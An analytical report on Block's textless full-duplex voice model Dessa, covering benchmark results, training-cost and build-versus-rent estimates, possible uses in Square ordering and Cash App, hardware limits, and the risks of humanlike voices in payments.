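The delay before a reply is the simplest thing to measure. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, and a pause of more than a second feels awkward. But a short delay alone can be misleading, because a model that talks constantly will always answer quickly but will also talk over anyone who stops to think.

Full-Duplex-Bench, the test on which dGSLM did so badly for relevance, therefore combines several measures. Its first version has 727 audio clips, some recorded from real people and some synthetic. Researchers play each clip to the model and record what it does. In one group of clips, the speaker pauses mid-thought, and the model should stay quiet. In another, the speaker finishes, and the model should start replying promptly. A third group tests whether the model produces backchannels about as often as human listeners did,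 and at similar moments. In the fourth, the speaker interrupts with a new request, and a language model scores the transcribed reply for relevance from 0 to 5.

The table gives some of the results. Lin and colleagues tested the first three models when they introduced the benchmark in 2025, and NVIDIA tested PersonaPlex for its release in early 2026. The pause figures are for the clips of real people.

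| Model | Spoke during the speaker's pause | Delay before replying | Relevance after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM | 94% | 0.35 seconds | 0.2 out of 5 |
| Moshi | 98% | 0.27 seconds | 0.8 out of 5 |
| Gemini Live, 2025 | 31% | 1.30 seconds | 3.4 out of 5 |
| PersonaPlex | 43% | 0.17 seconds | 4.3 out of 5 |

Moshi was quick partly because it rarely stayed silent when callers paused. Gemini Live spoke during far fewer pauses but took over a second to answer. PersonaPlex was the fastest of the four and gave the most relevant replies, but it still spoke during more than four in ten pauses, which would seem rude on a phone call. NVIDIA built PersonaPlex on Moshi and raised the relevance score from 0.8 to 4.3, which shows how quickly the field is moving. Google has had more than a year to improve on Gemini Live's result.

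A single score can hide a lot of variation. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains 7,997 recorded replies from 11 runs of the test on seven systems. Several runs differ only in the model's voice, instructions or weights, so researchers can see what each change does. Such comparisons would be especially useful for Dessa because, if the model picks its own voice, it may interrupt constantly in some voices but not in others.

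The first version of the benchmark uses short clips, which leaves an important gap. A model can handle each interruption well and still forget what the conversation was about five minutes earlier. Dessa made this kind of mistake in the guessing game, and a test of single exchanges would probably miss it. A later version addresses this by having an automated examiner talk to the model over several turns.

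Factual accuracy needs a different test, such as VoiceBench, which gives a voice assistant spoken prompts, including multiple-choice questions, instructions and attempts to trick it. NVIDIA's *Real-time Speech to Speech full duplex model for conversational AI* reports an average accuracy of 55.1 for VoiceChat, second among open full-duplex models. What seems to be an earlier NVIDIA page ranks it first, so another open model has probably overtaken it. NVIDIA scored the text that VoiceChat produces alongside its speech, so the result doesn't measure how the voice sounds. Dessa produces no such text, but researchers could transcribe its speech and score that. It would probably do badly because it learned its facts from conversation.

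Listener ratings come closest to testing what Block claims. Researchers ask people how natural recordings sound without telling them which model made each one. The results depend heavily on the method. In Sesame's 2025 tests, listeners had no clear preference between its model and a real person when they heard single sentences, but they preferred the person when they also heard the preceding conversation. A model can produce a sentence that sounds perfect by itself but doesn't quite fit the conversation. Dessa's clips would be a good subject for this kind of test.

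Dessa has no published results for blind comparisons with other models, the rate of wrongly timed interruptions or factual accuracy. SmartArena notes that Block has not said which languages the training recordings contained, so it is unclear whether Dessa can hold a conversation in languages other than English.

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Full-Duplex-Bench gives models audio and scores the audio they produce, so a textless model can take the same test as the others. If the clips average 20 seconds, a model running at conversational speed would finish all 727 in about four hours, presumably on the MacBook that Block mentions. Block may have run such tests privately. A company with excellent scores would normally want to publish them, so the lack of published scores counts slightly against Dessa, but a small research team may have thought that recordings would persuade more people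 than a table.

For now, Dessa's method appears to be unusual, and its voice is plausibly one of the most expressive. Journalists who heard Dessa beside GPT-Live-1 preferred Dessa's sound, which is a real achievement for seven researchers and a few interns. There is no evidence that Dessa leads in anything else. It is probably behind models that use text in knowledge and in following instructions, and Block certainly does less than Kyutai and NVIDIA to let other people check its work. An outside developer who wants a full-duplex model today can download PersonaPlex, measure its faults and try to fix them, but can only join a waiting list for Dessa.

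## Why build a voice model when Block could rent one?

Block was already renting voice AI for its Square phone-ordering service a year before it showed Dessa. In November 2025 the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced that its agents were powering the service, which answers a restaurant's calls and lets customers place and change orders as they would with staff. Block's stated reasons for making Dessa are curiosity, better understanding between people and AI, and safety, none of which is a product plan. Possible commercial reasons, such as cheaper calls, are inferences. Block may not have needed a strong commercial reason, because the final training run could have cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

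### Block's three reasons

Block's first listed reason is "curiosity (aka fun)". Babies learn to talk before they can read, and the lab wanted to see whether a model could do the same. It could not have found out by renting a model, because the commercial voice models all rely on text. The lab's advertisement for interns to work on "moonshots" suggests that it was curious before it had a model to defend, so Block is unlikely to have made up this reason afterwards.

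Block's second reason is that speech is the most natural way to interact with any intelligence, and that today's voice AI makes poor use of it. This is a good reason to want a better voice model, but not to train one without text, since Block could have started with Moshi, as Josh Talks did for Hindi.

To make its safety case, Block asks readers to imagine being in serious pain while a voice AI carries on without noticing. Even if Dessa would notice, people benefit only if they use Dessa or if other developers copy its method. Block has not yet made either possible.

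Of the three reasons, only curiosity required Block to train a model from sound alone. Block doesn't mention a customer, price or launch date for any of them. Four days after the announcement, PYMNTS's *Block’s Dessa Fixes the Conversation, Not the Checkout* (2026) reported that Block had announced no link between Dessa and the talking kiosk that Square sells to restaurants.

### What Dorsey has said about voice

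On 19 May 2026 Dorsey told a J.P. Morgan conference in Boston that voice interactions with AI would be "the definitive interface of the future", Payments Dive reported. He complained that Cash App was not interactive enough, and said that being able to "talk with your money" would let people get more out of it and even build their own features. Quartr's summary of the talk, *Block (XYZ) J.P. Morgan 54th Annual Global Technology, Media and Communications Conference* (2026), adds that he questioned whether cards and apps were still the right formats.

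This explains why Block would want a voice interface, but a company can offer one without owning the model behind it. Block had recently done something similar in text with its customer assistants, Moneybot in Cash App and Managerbot in Square, which use open-source models that Block tuned for speed and taking action, according to Quartr. Voice may also have been a small part of the talk. Block (2026) left the remark out of its own account and instead quoted Dorsey on "truly inventing on the interface", without saying what kind of interface.

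Unlike most executives who make predictions like this, Dorsey can act on his without anyone else's agreement, because the lab reports to him. His belief in voice is probably one reason Block kept paying for the research, although he has not said so.

Dorsey also spoke at ElevenLabs' summit in San Francisco in November 2025, where the company named Square as a customer. He and Mati Staniszewski, who runs ElevenLabs, discussed how AI and voice are changing the way people build and communicate. According to ElevenLabs' *A conversation with Mati Staniszewski and Jack Dorsey*, he said "the cost of getting to something that you can feel is almost zero". That is true mainly for people who build with someone else's models, so if anything it favors renting. His own lab may already have been working on Dessa. If so, he was praising what a supplier made possible while paying for research that might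 one day replace that supplier. Large customers often do this, and it suggests he did not think Block had to choose between renting and building.

### Commercial reasons that Block has not given

The most obvious inference is that Block wanted to lower its costs. IT之家 suggested that running the model on users' own devices could let Block offer merchants and consumers more voice products for less money. Block would then pay almost nothing for each extra minute of conversation. But the device Block names, a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip, cost over $3,000 at launch, while Square's whole AI kiosk costs $1,999, according to PYMNTS. Either a version of Dessa that ran on Square's own hardware or a decision to move phone ordering to Dessa would be strong evidence for this motive.

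Block may also want to depend less on suppliers, who can raise prices or withdraw a model. According to Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, ElevenLabs creates "switching costs" by selling a full set of products around its models. Square would have to rebuild and retest a restaurant service built on those products before it could leave. At Block's 2025 investor day, Owen Jennings described a plan to "remove dependencies and single points of failure" for bitcoin, not AI (Block, 2025). For AI, Block has a cheaper protection than building its own model. According to AI Engineer, its teams share an internal platform that can route work to different models, and Block designs its quality tests not to depend on any one model. Block could confirm this motive by replacing ElevenLabs with Dessa, or by listing reliance on voice suppliers as a risk in its annual report.

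A third possible reason is privacy. Someone who asks Cash App about a missed loan payment might want the recording to stay on their phone. Dessa can run without sending audio to a server, but so far only on a powerful laptop, and Block doesn't mention privacy when it describes running the model locally. In phone ordering, Square treats the record of a call as a benefit. Restaurant Dive quoted Square as saying that it logs every interaction so that restaurants can see call summaries, customers' questions and patterns in the orders. Dessa could still keep the audio on the device and send only a summary. If Block released a version for phones and promised in writing that recordings would stay there, that would show that it cares about privacy.

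Owning the model would also give Block a voice that its rivals cannot license. Toast, which competes with Square for restaurants, can buy the same ElevenLabs service that Square uses. However, Block could get a distinctive sound much more easily by hiring an actor and having a supplier copy the actor's voice for its exclusive use. Dessa is also an odd choice for a company that wants a recognisable voice, since Block says the model picks its own. Block could keep the natural conversation to itself, but only until someone else matches it. This motive would look likely if Block trained Dessa to keep one voice and sold access to nobody, and it would be ruled out if Block published the weights, because rivals could then use them.

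The last inference is that Block wanted attention. Dorsey announced Dessa himself, eleven days before Block's third-quarter results and shortly before the company began selling Builderlab. The timing is weak evidence, because a company that reports every three months is always within about seven weeks of a set of results. Block also keeps the model closed, which limits how much attention researchers can give it, even though Dorsey considers open source the best way to attract outside developers, according to 商傳媒. The inference would be stronger if Block used Dessa to attract researchers in job advertisements or featured it prominently in letters to shareholders.

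Attention is nevertheless the one commercial benefit that Block can get from Dessa as it is. The other four would need a product.

### What the training may have cost

Suppose Block spent 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, training Dessa on its single GB200 NVL72 rack. At the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use for training, the rack can do at most about 1.8 × 10^17 operations a second. In practice the processors spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 35% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. The total is then

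1.8 × 10^17 × 0.35 × 2.6 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 operations,

or roughly half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Running 72 processors for 720 hours takes 51,840 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, that comes to about $207,000. If Block owns the rack, it paid no rent, but it gave up a month of other work on the machine.

The length of the run is undisclosed, so the real figures could be far from these. The table changes only the assumed length.

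| Length of the final run | Operations | Compared with GPT-3 | Cost at $4 per processor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.8 × 10^22 | about an eighth | $48,000 |
| 30 days | 1.6 × 10^23 | about half | $207,000 |
| 90 days | 4.9 × 10^23 | about 1.6 times | $622,000 |
| 1 year | 2.0 × 10^24 | about 6 times | $2.5 million |

Block's claim about its hardware is plausible without a breakthrough in efficiency, because a single rack is enough to train a model of this kind. Researchers estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, a model the size of Moshi, with 7 billion parameters, could be trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens in the 30-day run. If each of two speakers takes 100 audio tokens a second, that is over 5 million hours of conversation, which is more than even the larger estimates of Dessa's training speech, at around 4 million hours.

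The final run is probably a small part of the cost. Researchers usually train many smaller or unsuccessful models before one works, and Block calls the problem "brutal". If those experiments used ten times as much computing as the final run, they cost about $2 million. Seven researchers at $400,000 a year each, including benefits and shares, would cost another $2.8 million. With the final run, these guesses add up to about $5 million for one year's work, and the lab may well have needed longer.

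That leaves out the recordings, which could have cost almost nothing or more than everything else combined. If a company paid each of two speakers $15 an hour, the 26,000 hours that Josh Talks used for its Hindi model would cost $780,000. The 83,000 hours that Dessa might have needed, on a low estimate, would cost $2.5 million, and 2.5 million hours would cost $75 million. Block is unlikely to have spent that much on an experiment, so if Dessa learned from millions of hours, most of the recordings probably already existed. Block has not said where it got them or what it paid.

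All of these sums except the last are tiny for Block. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about $6.9 million a day on product development. A $207,000 training run equals about 43 minutes of that spending, and the $5 million project about 17 hours. Outsiders could not spot such a project in the accounts, because Block's quarterly development spending varies by more than that. It fell by $14 million between the second and third quarters of 2025, from $725 million to $711 million, according to Google's financial data.

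### When would building be cheaper than renting?

Suppose Block pays a fixed cost F to build its own model and a running cost c for each minute of conversation, while a supplier would charge p per minute. Running its own model saves Block p − c per minute, so Block recovers the fixed cost after F/(p − c) minutes. If the fixed cost is $5 million, the rental price is 8 cents per minute and the running cost is 1 cent per minute, that takes about 71 million minutes.

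A restaurant that takes 30 three-minute calls a day uses about 33,000 minutes a year. About 2,200 such restaurants would together reach break-even within a year. Square could plausibly find that many, since it was offering Managerbot to more than a million sellers in May, according to Block.

The prices in this example are assumptions. Square's rate with ElevenLabs is not public, and a customer of Square's size would normally get a discount. The next table shows how the answer changes with the rental price and the fixed cost when the running cost stays at 1 cent.

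| Fixed cost | Rental price per minute | Minutes to break even | Restaurants needed to do so in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 8 cents | 71 million | 2,200 |
| $5 million | 4 cents | 167 million | 5,100 |
| $5 million | 2 cents | 500 million | 15,200 |
| $20 million | 8 cents | 286 million | 8,700 |
| $20 million | 4 cents | 667 million | 20,300 |
| $20 million | 2 cents | 2 billion | 60,900 |

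The fixed cost of a finished product may be closer to $20 million, because Block would have to pay engineers to connect Dessa to menus and phone lines, test it and keep it running. The fixed cost also recurs. If the lab needs $5 million a year to keep up with its rivals, Block has to reach the break-even point every year, while competition pushes the rental price down.

The running cost could also easily be more than 1 cent a minute. A processor that rents for $4 an hour costs 6.7 cents a minute, so it has to handle about seven calls at once to bring the cost down to 1 cent a minute for each call. Dessa can run on a laptop, so a much more powerful data-centre processor could probably manage that. But restaurants get most of their calls around lunch and dinner. If the processors run at a third of their capacity on average, each would have to handle about 20 calls at once at the busiest times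 to average seven. A supplier with customers in many industries and time zones can keep its machines busier.

The rental price may also cover more than Dessa provides. A service such as Square's has to understand the order, check it against the menu and send it to the kitchen. If Block still had to buy a language model and a phone connection, only the part of the bill that Dessa replaces counts as savings.

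Block could also adapt NVIDIA's open model, PersonaPlex, and run it on its own processors or, in time, even on its customers' devices. This would avoid both ElevenLabs' charge per minute and the cost of training a model from scratch. If PersonaPlex cost the same 1 cent a minute to run as Dessa, no number of calls would repay the extra cost of building Dessa. To be justified on cost alone, Dessa must therefore be cheaper to run than the open models as well as cheaper than renting. Block has published nothing that shows whether it is.

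### Is renting the better choice?

Renting a voice model or adapting an open one is clearly safer for a product that Square has to sell next year. ElevenLabs raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion, according to TechCrunch's *ElevenLabs CEO*, which is a hundred times the $5 million estimated for Dessa. Staniszewski, the CEO, told TechCrunch that voice models had recently gone beyond imitating emotion and intonation and now worked together with the reasoning of large language models. Dessa isn't paired with a large language model, and reasoning is its main weakness. A lab of seven researchers could produce the most natural voice of October 2026 and still be behind a year later, because customers who rent get each improvement as soon as the supplier releases it.

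Block would also gain less from owning a voice than a company whose main product is speech would. Merchants choose Square largely for its payments, hardware and software, and many would not know or care who made the voice on their phone line. In the transcript that Block published, Jennings named its hardware, networks, bitcoin technology and ability to judge borrowers as the product capabilities that set it apart. An excellent voice might win some customers, but few will leave over a rented one that is nearly as good.

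The specialists' advantage in labelled recordings may not last, though. Sequoia Capital describes how ElevenLabs worked with voice coaches to label the emotion in its recordings, and argues that data of this quality is harder for competitors to copy than a model's design. Dessa apparently learned to sound moved or amused from unlabelled conversations, which Block could not have found out by renting a model. If that method keeps improving as Block adds recordings, a small lab could avoid labelling, one of the most expensive parts of the work.

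Dessa could also save Block money even if it never answers a customer's call, because a supplier is more likely to offer a discount to a customer who can credibly leave. If Square used 100 million rented minutes a year, a reduction of 1 cent a minute would save $1 million, about a fifth of what the lab might cost. But Block can credibly threaten to leave only if Dessa can do the job, and so far Dessa can't reliably keep track of whether a guessing game has ended.

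Saving money is therefore a weak reason to build Dessa, but trying it as research is reasonable. The experiment probably cost Block less than a day's development spending, and it kept together people who had worked on generated speech since at least 2019. Block can also keep renting while the lab works. Before switching any calls to Dessa, Square could play the same thousand recorded orders to Dessa, the rented service and an adapted PersonaPlex, and count how many each gets right.

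## What could Dessa do in Square and Cash App?

Dessa would probably be most useful in Square's phone-ordering service, where callers interact only by voice. Block has not announced plans to use it there or in any other product. Because Dessa was trained without text, it would need other software to read menus, prices and account balances. It would be less useful in Cash App, where mistakes are more serious and customers can check most figures faster on a screen.

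### The assistants Block already offers

Square restaurants could take automated phone orders through the voice AI company SoundHound as early as 2022, according to Square (2022). Square launched its own service in October 2025, and ElevenLabs said a month later that its agents powered it. Square's undated merchant guide, *Take orders with AI powered voice ordering*, does not name a speech supplier, so it is unclear whether ElevenLabs still powers the service.

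At the launch, Square (2025) said that the service "answers 100% of incoming calls" and that callers could ask deep questions. According to the guide, however, the AI can discuss menu items and a caller's online order, but Square has not trained it to answer questions about opening hours, the restaurant's location, reservations or catering. When it can't help, it notifies the restaurant, and somebody there has to follow up. Square has not said how many restaurants use the service.

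The Square Kiosk went on sale on 14 October 2026, nine days before Block showed Dessa. Fast Casual's *Square launches AI voice-ordering kiosk for restaurants* (2026) reported that guests can switch between speaking and tapping as they order. According to Square, they can say a whole order at once, and if they ask what's good for kids, the screen shows only dishes for kids. Voice ordering works only in English and in the United States. The one early customer Fast Casual quotes, Boba Nation Grand's chief executive, said tests had gone well and the company planned to use more kiosks this year. Square's product page doesn't name the kiosk's speech model.

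Square made its assistant for merchants, Squaremates (formerly Managerbot), available to all its US sellers on 12 November. It can find customers who have stopped coming and draft a discount for them, or compare wages with sales and propose a cheaper staff schedule. The merchant decides what goes ahead. Much of its output is charts, schedules and emails, which are hard to deliver by voice. Square added voice control to the mobile version of an earlier assistant, Square AI, in 2025, but it is unclear whether Squaremates has voice control or whose speech recogniser it would use.

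Cash App customers can ask Moneybot about their money. By the second quarter of 2026, more than a million accounts were messaging it each week, according to Pulse 2.0's *Block*, an article on that quarter's results. That is under 2% of the 59 million accounts that used Cash App in June, though a monthly count of Moneybot users would be higher. Block has not named a speech model for Moneybot.

### One phone order from start to finish

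Suppose someone calls a Greek restaurant and says, "Two chicken gyros, one without onions, a spanakopita, a large fries, no, wait, a small, and a lemonade." The order includes five items, one special request and one change of mind.

The system first has to hear the whole order. Callers often stop to read the menu or ask a friend what they want. A cascade may take the pause after "spanakopita" as the end of the order and start reading it back. A full-duplex model can stay quiet, or say "mm-hm" to show the line is still working. If the spanakopita has sold out, it can also say so before the caller plans the rest of the meal around it. Dessa's timing would help most at this stage, if it is as good with strangers as in Block's recordings.

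However, a backchannel can mislead a caller who is placing an order. Block lists "got it!" among the sounds Dessa makes to show that it is following. In a chat this only means "go on", but a caller who says "no onions, I'm allergic" and hears "got it!" will reasonably assume that the kitchen knows. Block would have to make sure Dessa said this only after the software had recorded the request.

Next, the system must match the words to the restaurant's menu. Square keeps a record for each item, with its price and options. The software must find the record for fries, set the size to small, and attach "no onions" to one gyro but not the other. Some callers say "yee-ro" and others "jy-ro", and both must lead to the same record. Dessa may well recognize either pronunciation, since it was trained on many people's speech. But it can't look up the record, and it can't determine from a general knowledge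 of fries whether this restaurant sells them.

Block could try having a speech synthesiser read the menu to Dessa before each call. Reading a menu of 80 items, of ten words each, would take over five minutes. At 100 audio tokens a second, that is 32,000 tokens, compared with about 1,100 for the same menu as text. Dessa would have to use all of it correctly, although it lost track of a guessing game with one object at a time. The recording would also go out of date whenever a dish sold out, whereas Square's kiosks receive changes to prices and stock automatically.

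The system should then read the order back from the record it has made. If it relied on the conversation instead, it might correctly say "small fries" while the kitchen made large fries, and the caller would have no way to notice.

Square's software can calculate the price and tax exactly, so the speech model should only announce the total. In the current phone service, Square texts the caller a link during the call, where they can check the items, change them and pay online. Square sends the order to the kitchen only after the caller pays, and callers can't pay at the counter instead.

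A better voice would do little for this last step, paying through the link. According to the guide, merchants who can't find an order should check whether the customer finished paying. A caller who is driving, or who hangs up and forgets the link, won't get their food even if the conversation went well. Block could learn how much a better voice is worth by counting how many callers give up during the conversation and how many at the link. If most leave at the link, Square should fix the payment step first.

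Natural timing matters less at the kiosk, because the guest can see the order build up on the screen and correct it by touch. The kiosk's three directional microphones and noise filter help it pick out a voice in a busy room. But families at a kiosk also talk to each other, and a model that listens all the time would have to distinguish those conversations from speech meant for it. Dessa would need testing on this, because it could add an unwanted item to the bill if it responded to a child arguing with a parent.

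Block has also been selling conversational AI on its ability to help customers order, not on its expressiveness. In QSR Web's *Square launches AI-powered kiosk for QSR's* (2026), Thomas Templeton, who leads Block's hardware business, said that conversational AI "does what existing self-ordering solutions can't", and gave answering menu questions and making informed recommendations as examples. Both depend on facts about the restaurant, which Dessa lacks.

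### Why 97% accuracy is not enough

If a system gets each item right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a whole order of n items right with probability pⁿ. At 97% accuracy per item, it gets about 86% of five-item orders fully right (0.97⁵), so about one in seven contains a mistake.

| Accuracy per item | Three-item orders fully right | Five-item orders fully right | Ten-item orders fully right |
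|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |

A restaurant that takes 30 five-item orders a day would get about four wrong at 97% accuracy per item, and one or two wrong at 99%. Each mistake can mean a refund, wasted food and a lost customer.

Mistakes in real calls are not independent, because a bad phone connection can cause several in the same order. For a given accuracy per item, the share of fully correct orders is therefore higher than in the table, but the incorrect orders contain more mistakes. Options lower that share by adding more things to get right. A gyro without onions, with a choice of two breads, has three, so a five-item order can easily have ten.

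Callers can catch some of these errors in the texted cart. If they notice three out of four wrong orders before they pay, the share of orders that reach the kitchen with errors falls from 14% to 3.5%. This check would work just as well if Dessa took the call. Dessa's place in the table is unknown. Square's guide gives no accuracy figures for the current phone service either, so a merchant could not tell whether a change of model had improved accuracy.

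### Three ways to connect Dessa to a menu

Dessa needs grounding, which means tying what it says to an outside record such as a menu. Block's assistants already have this because the company's internal platform connects its models to tools. Dorsey said of the platform, "When a better model ships we can switch." Switching is easy when both models read and write text, but Dessa does neither, so Block would have to build something extra around it.

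Block could pair Dessa with a text model that does the task. A speech recogniser would pass the caller's words to the text model, which would find the items, check the stock and choose what to tell the caller. Dessa can't read text, so Block would have to play it the result as speech that the caller can't hear, or train it to take the result as a new set of codes. Dessa could say "let me check" during the lookup, which might take a second or two. Block could also replace the text model whenever a better one came out.

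The handover is the weak point in this arrangement. Dessa might turn "sold out" into "running a bit low", or keep chatting after the answer has arrived. Block could prevent this by making Dessa repeat names and prices word for word, but those sentences would probably sound read aloud. As the text model supplies more of the wording, the system also becomes more like a cascade, though one with an unusually good voice.

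Block could instead train Dessa to issue structured commands as it speaks, using codes the caller doesn't hear for actions such as adding an item or changing a size. *DuplexSLA* already has a silent channel of this kind for text. This should be the fastest way to fill a cart because Dessa wouldn't have to wait for a recogniser. Dessa could also use information that a transcript leaves out. For example, a caller who says "large?" with a rising tone may be asking the price, not ordering.

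This would take much more training. Block would need thousands of recorded orders with the correct commands attached, and a model trained on some restaurants' dishes would still have to handle a new restaurant's menu on its first day. One solution is a command that marks where in the recording the caller named the dish, so that separate software could match the sound with the menu. Mistakes would be hard to investigate without a transcript. Training on so many orders might also make Dessa less expressive, although nobody can say by how much until Block tries it. The commands also only send information out, so Dessa would still need a way to receive updates, such as the kitchen running out of lemonade.

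The simplest option is to transcribe the call in parallel. Dessa would talk to the caller as it does now, while a speech recogniser transcribed both sides and a text model filled the cart from the transcript. This would add no delay and would not affect Dessa's voice. It would also produce the call summary that restaurants already get from Square. But no information would flow back to Dessa. It could sell a dish that had run out or make up a price, and the caller would find out only when the cart arrived. If the caller then complained, Dessa would have no access to the cart's contents.

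Parallel transcription would be the easiest way to run a trial, because the texted cart already lets callers correct mistakes. A service that restaurants depend on would need to pair Dessa with a text model, or something equally well grounded, because some errors don't show up in a cart. For example, the kiosk already answers questions about allergies, and if Dessa invented an answer about nuts, the order could look correct and still put the customer in hospital.

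Block could avoid much of this work by using NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, which already accepts a written prompt where developers could include a short menu and the day's specials. PersonaPlex might still get the order wrong, and it too would need a connection to the cart. Dessa would justify the extra engineering only if restaurants or their customers found it noticeably better to talk to.

### Cash App as a protector

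In May, Dorsey described a Cash App that works as a "protector that's constantly watching your inputs and your outflows", Payments Dive reported. It would predict what customers might do or need next, and work nonstop to protect their money and help it grow. Most of that job is watching transactions, which software can do without a voice, so Dessa could contribute only when the app and the customer talk.

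A customer might ask, "Can I pay my rent on Friday?" The answer depends on the current balance, the next pay cheque, the rent, a phone bill and a loan repayment. If the system gets each of these five figures right 97% of the time, it gets all five right only 86% of the time, as with the restaurant order. A diner finds out about a wrong item when the food arrives, but the customer may not discover a wrong figure until the rent payment fails. In Block's recordings, Dessa sounded sincere when it invented a job and a baby son, and it could invent a bank balance just as convincingly.

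Moving money raises the cost of a mistake much further. At 97% accuracy, a system makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 requests. If the requests are for $5 coffees, replacing the wrong ones costs $150. If they are for $500 transfers and the wrong people receive and keep the money, the loss is $15,000. To limit that loss to $150, the system would need to be 99.97% accurate. Speech makes that accuracy harder to reach, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike in English.

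Large banks have been cautious because they worry about who is liable if an AI buys something by mistake or somebody misuses it, according to NewsNation's *Cash App’s Moneybot might know your spending habits better than you do*. The article describes Cash App as moving ahead without hesitation. Other companies limit what the AI can reach. The trading app Robinhood planned to let AI agents trade only from a separate account that the customer funds, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). The customer would approve each order unless they chose otherwise. A bad agent could lose everything in that account but not the customer's other money.

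Cash App could apply the same idea to voice. The customer would discuss the transfer with Dessa, the app would show the amount and the recipient, and the customer would approve it with a fingerprint or a code. Squaremates already works this way for merchants, proposing actions and leaving the decision to the seller. Having to look at the phone makes talking less convenient, but the approval step is worth it because the payment may be impossible to reverse.

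Dessa might help protect customers by detecting fear in their voices. A customer who sounds frightened while sending money to a stranger may be acting under pressure, and Dessa could suggest waiting an hour. But it has not yet shown this ability, and rare events are hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose one transfer in 1,000 is made under pressure. A system that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary transfers would raise about 5,085 alarms in every 100,000 transfers. Only 90 of them, fewer than 2%, would be justified. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each one only prompts a gentle question, but not if it blocks the payment.

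Block also has a legal reason to be careful with the word "protector". In July it agreed to pay $45 million to settle allegations by 46 states that it had misled consumers about how safe Cash App was, according to PYMNTS's *Block Pays $45 Million to Settle 46-State Probe Into Cash App Fraud* (2026). If Block advertised a protector that then missed a theft, regulators could fairly ask whether it had again promised more safety than it provided.

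Spoken answers could be very useful to customers who are blind, have difficulty reading or have their hands full. For most balance questions, though, checking the screen is quicker, and many people would rather not discuss their money aloud in public.

### A high-end laptop is not a till or a phone

The MacBook Pro that Block names for running Dessa is far more powerful than the computers on most shop and restaurant counters. Square has not published its kiosk's processor or memory, but comparable devices give an idea of the gap. One such device is the iPad with Apple's A16 chip, which fits a stand Square sells for turning an iPad into a till or kiosk. Clover, a rival of Square, describes its own kiosk's hardware in its developer notes, and Stripe's *Verifone UX700* describes the hardware of a payment terminal that Stripe sells.

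| Device | Memory | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro with M4 Max | 36 GB or more | Apple M4 Max |
| iPad (A16) | 6 GB | Apple A16 |
| Clover Kiosk | 4 GB | Snapdragon 660 |
| Verifone UX700 terminal | 2 GB | quad-core, 1.3 GHz |

The device needs fast memory as well as enough of it, because the processor has to read nearly all of the model's weights at every step of producing speech. Suppose Dessa is as large as Moshi, with 7 billion parameters, and also takes 12.5 steps a second. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 14 GB, so the processor has to read about 175 GB a second. The M4 Max can read at least 410 GB a second, but the A16 can read only about 50.

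Developers can compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would shrink to 3.5 GB, and the iPad would have to read 44 GB a second. In theory it could just keep up, with little capacity left for the menu, the payment software or anything else. Such heavy compression also usually reduces quality somewhat. Dessa's size is undisclosed, so it could be easier or harder to shrink than this example. If an M4 Max is the minimum, and not just the machine the team happened to test, Dessa is probably more demanding to run than the version of Moshi that works on ordinary Apple laptops.

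Block could build kiosks with more powerful hardware, but this is a bad time to do so. Memory costs were continuing to put pressure on its hardware business, according to StatementDog's summary of the company's second-quarter investor call, *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. One powerful Mac in the back office could also serve several kiosks. That would make sense for a large restaurant with an unreliable internet connection, but hardly for a café with a single kiosk.

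Block could still run Dessa on its own servers. A phone order reaches the restaurant's AI through a data centre anyway, so the size of the till doesn't matter. The kiosk has Wi-Fi and a wired connection, and a phone with Cash App is nearly always online. Sending the sound to a server and back might add a twentieth of a second on a good connection, which few people would notice. But Block would have to pay for the computing in every call, and customers would lose the privacy of a model that runs on their own device.

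## What risks does a humanlike voice bring to a payments company?

A humanlike voice can lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. Scammers can use one to talk people into sending money, and a company's own assistant can sound caring while failing to help. Block has more at stake than most developers of voice AI, because Cash App customers can send money within seconds, and federal and state regulators have acted against the company over fraud on the app. Block argues that AI is also dangerous when it can't hear how people feel. Research partly supports this argument, but Block has not shown that Dessa would make anyone safer.

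### Does hearing distress make an AI safer?

A model can sound concerned without recognizing a speaker's emotion or helping them. Block warns that AI is becoming more powerful while remaining "nearly deaf to the emotion in our voices", but recognizing emotion helps only if the model then responds appropriately.

A voice assistant can sound sympathetic without protecting the customer. Suppose a Cash App customer says in a shaking voice, "I need to send $2,000 to your support agent." An assistant that detects the fear might say "oh no, that sounds stressful" and then prepare the payment, just as an assistant that processes only the words would. The customer is safer only if the assistant stops, explains that support staff have no reason to ask for a transfer, and finds a person to help, all of which it could do in a flat, robotic voice.

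Hume's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* similarly distinguishes between how well voice AI understands, expresses and responds. Hume sells evaluations of this kind, so it benefits if developers want a new measure. But the distinction is useful, because a single score could hide that an assistant sounds kind but still sends money when it shouldn't.

Many models receive the sound but still fail at the hearing stage. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), Chen, Guo and colleagues tested whether six audio models judged a speaker's emotion from the words or the voice, and found that they relied mostly on the words. The models tended to call the speaker neutral when the words were neutral, and they did badly when the voice contradicted the words. In *Trustworthy Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ivry (2026) also found that text can dominate a model's judgement even when the audio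 is available, though that work used synthetic dialogues in English.

Yosha, Maimon and Adi's *StressTest* (2025) resembles Block's example of the stolen code. The researchers asked models what a speaker meant when the stress fell on different words of the same sentence. Leading models did poorly, but one that they trained on synthetic examples did much better.

These studies suggest that Block is right about a real weakness, but they don't show that training without text fixes it. Speech still contains words, and Dessa could learn to rely on them as other models do. The improvement in *StressTest* also came from synthetic speech, which Block says it did not use. Nobody has published a test of this kind on Dessa.

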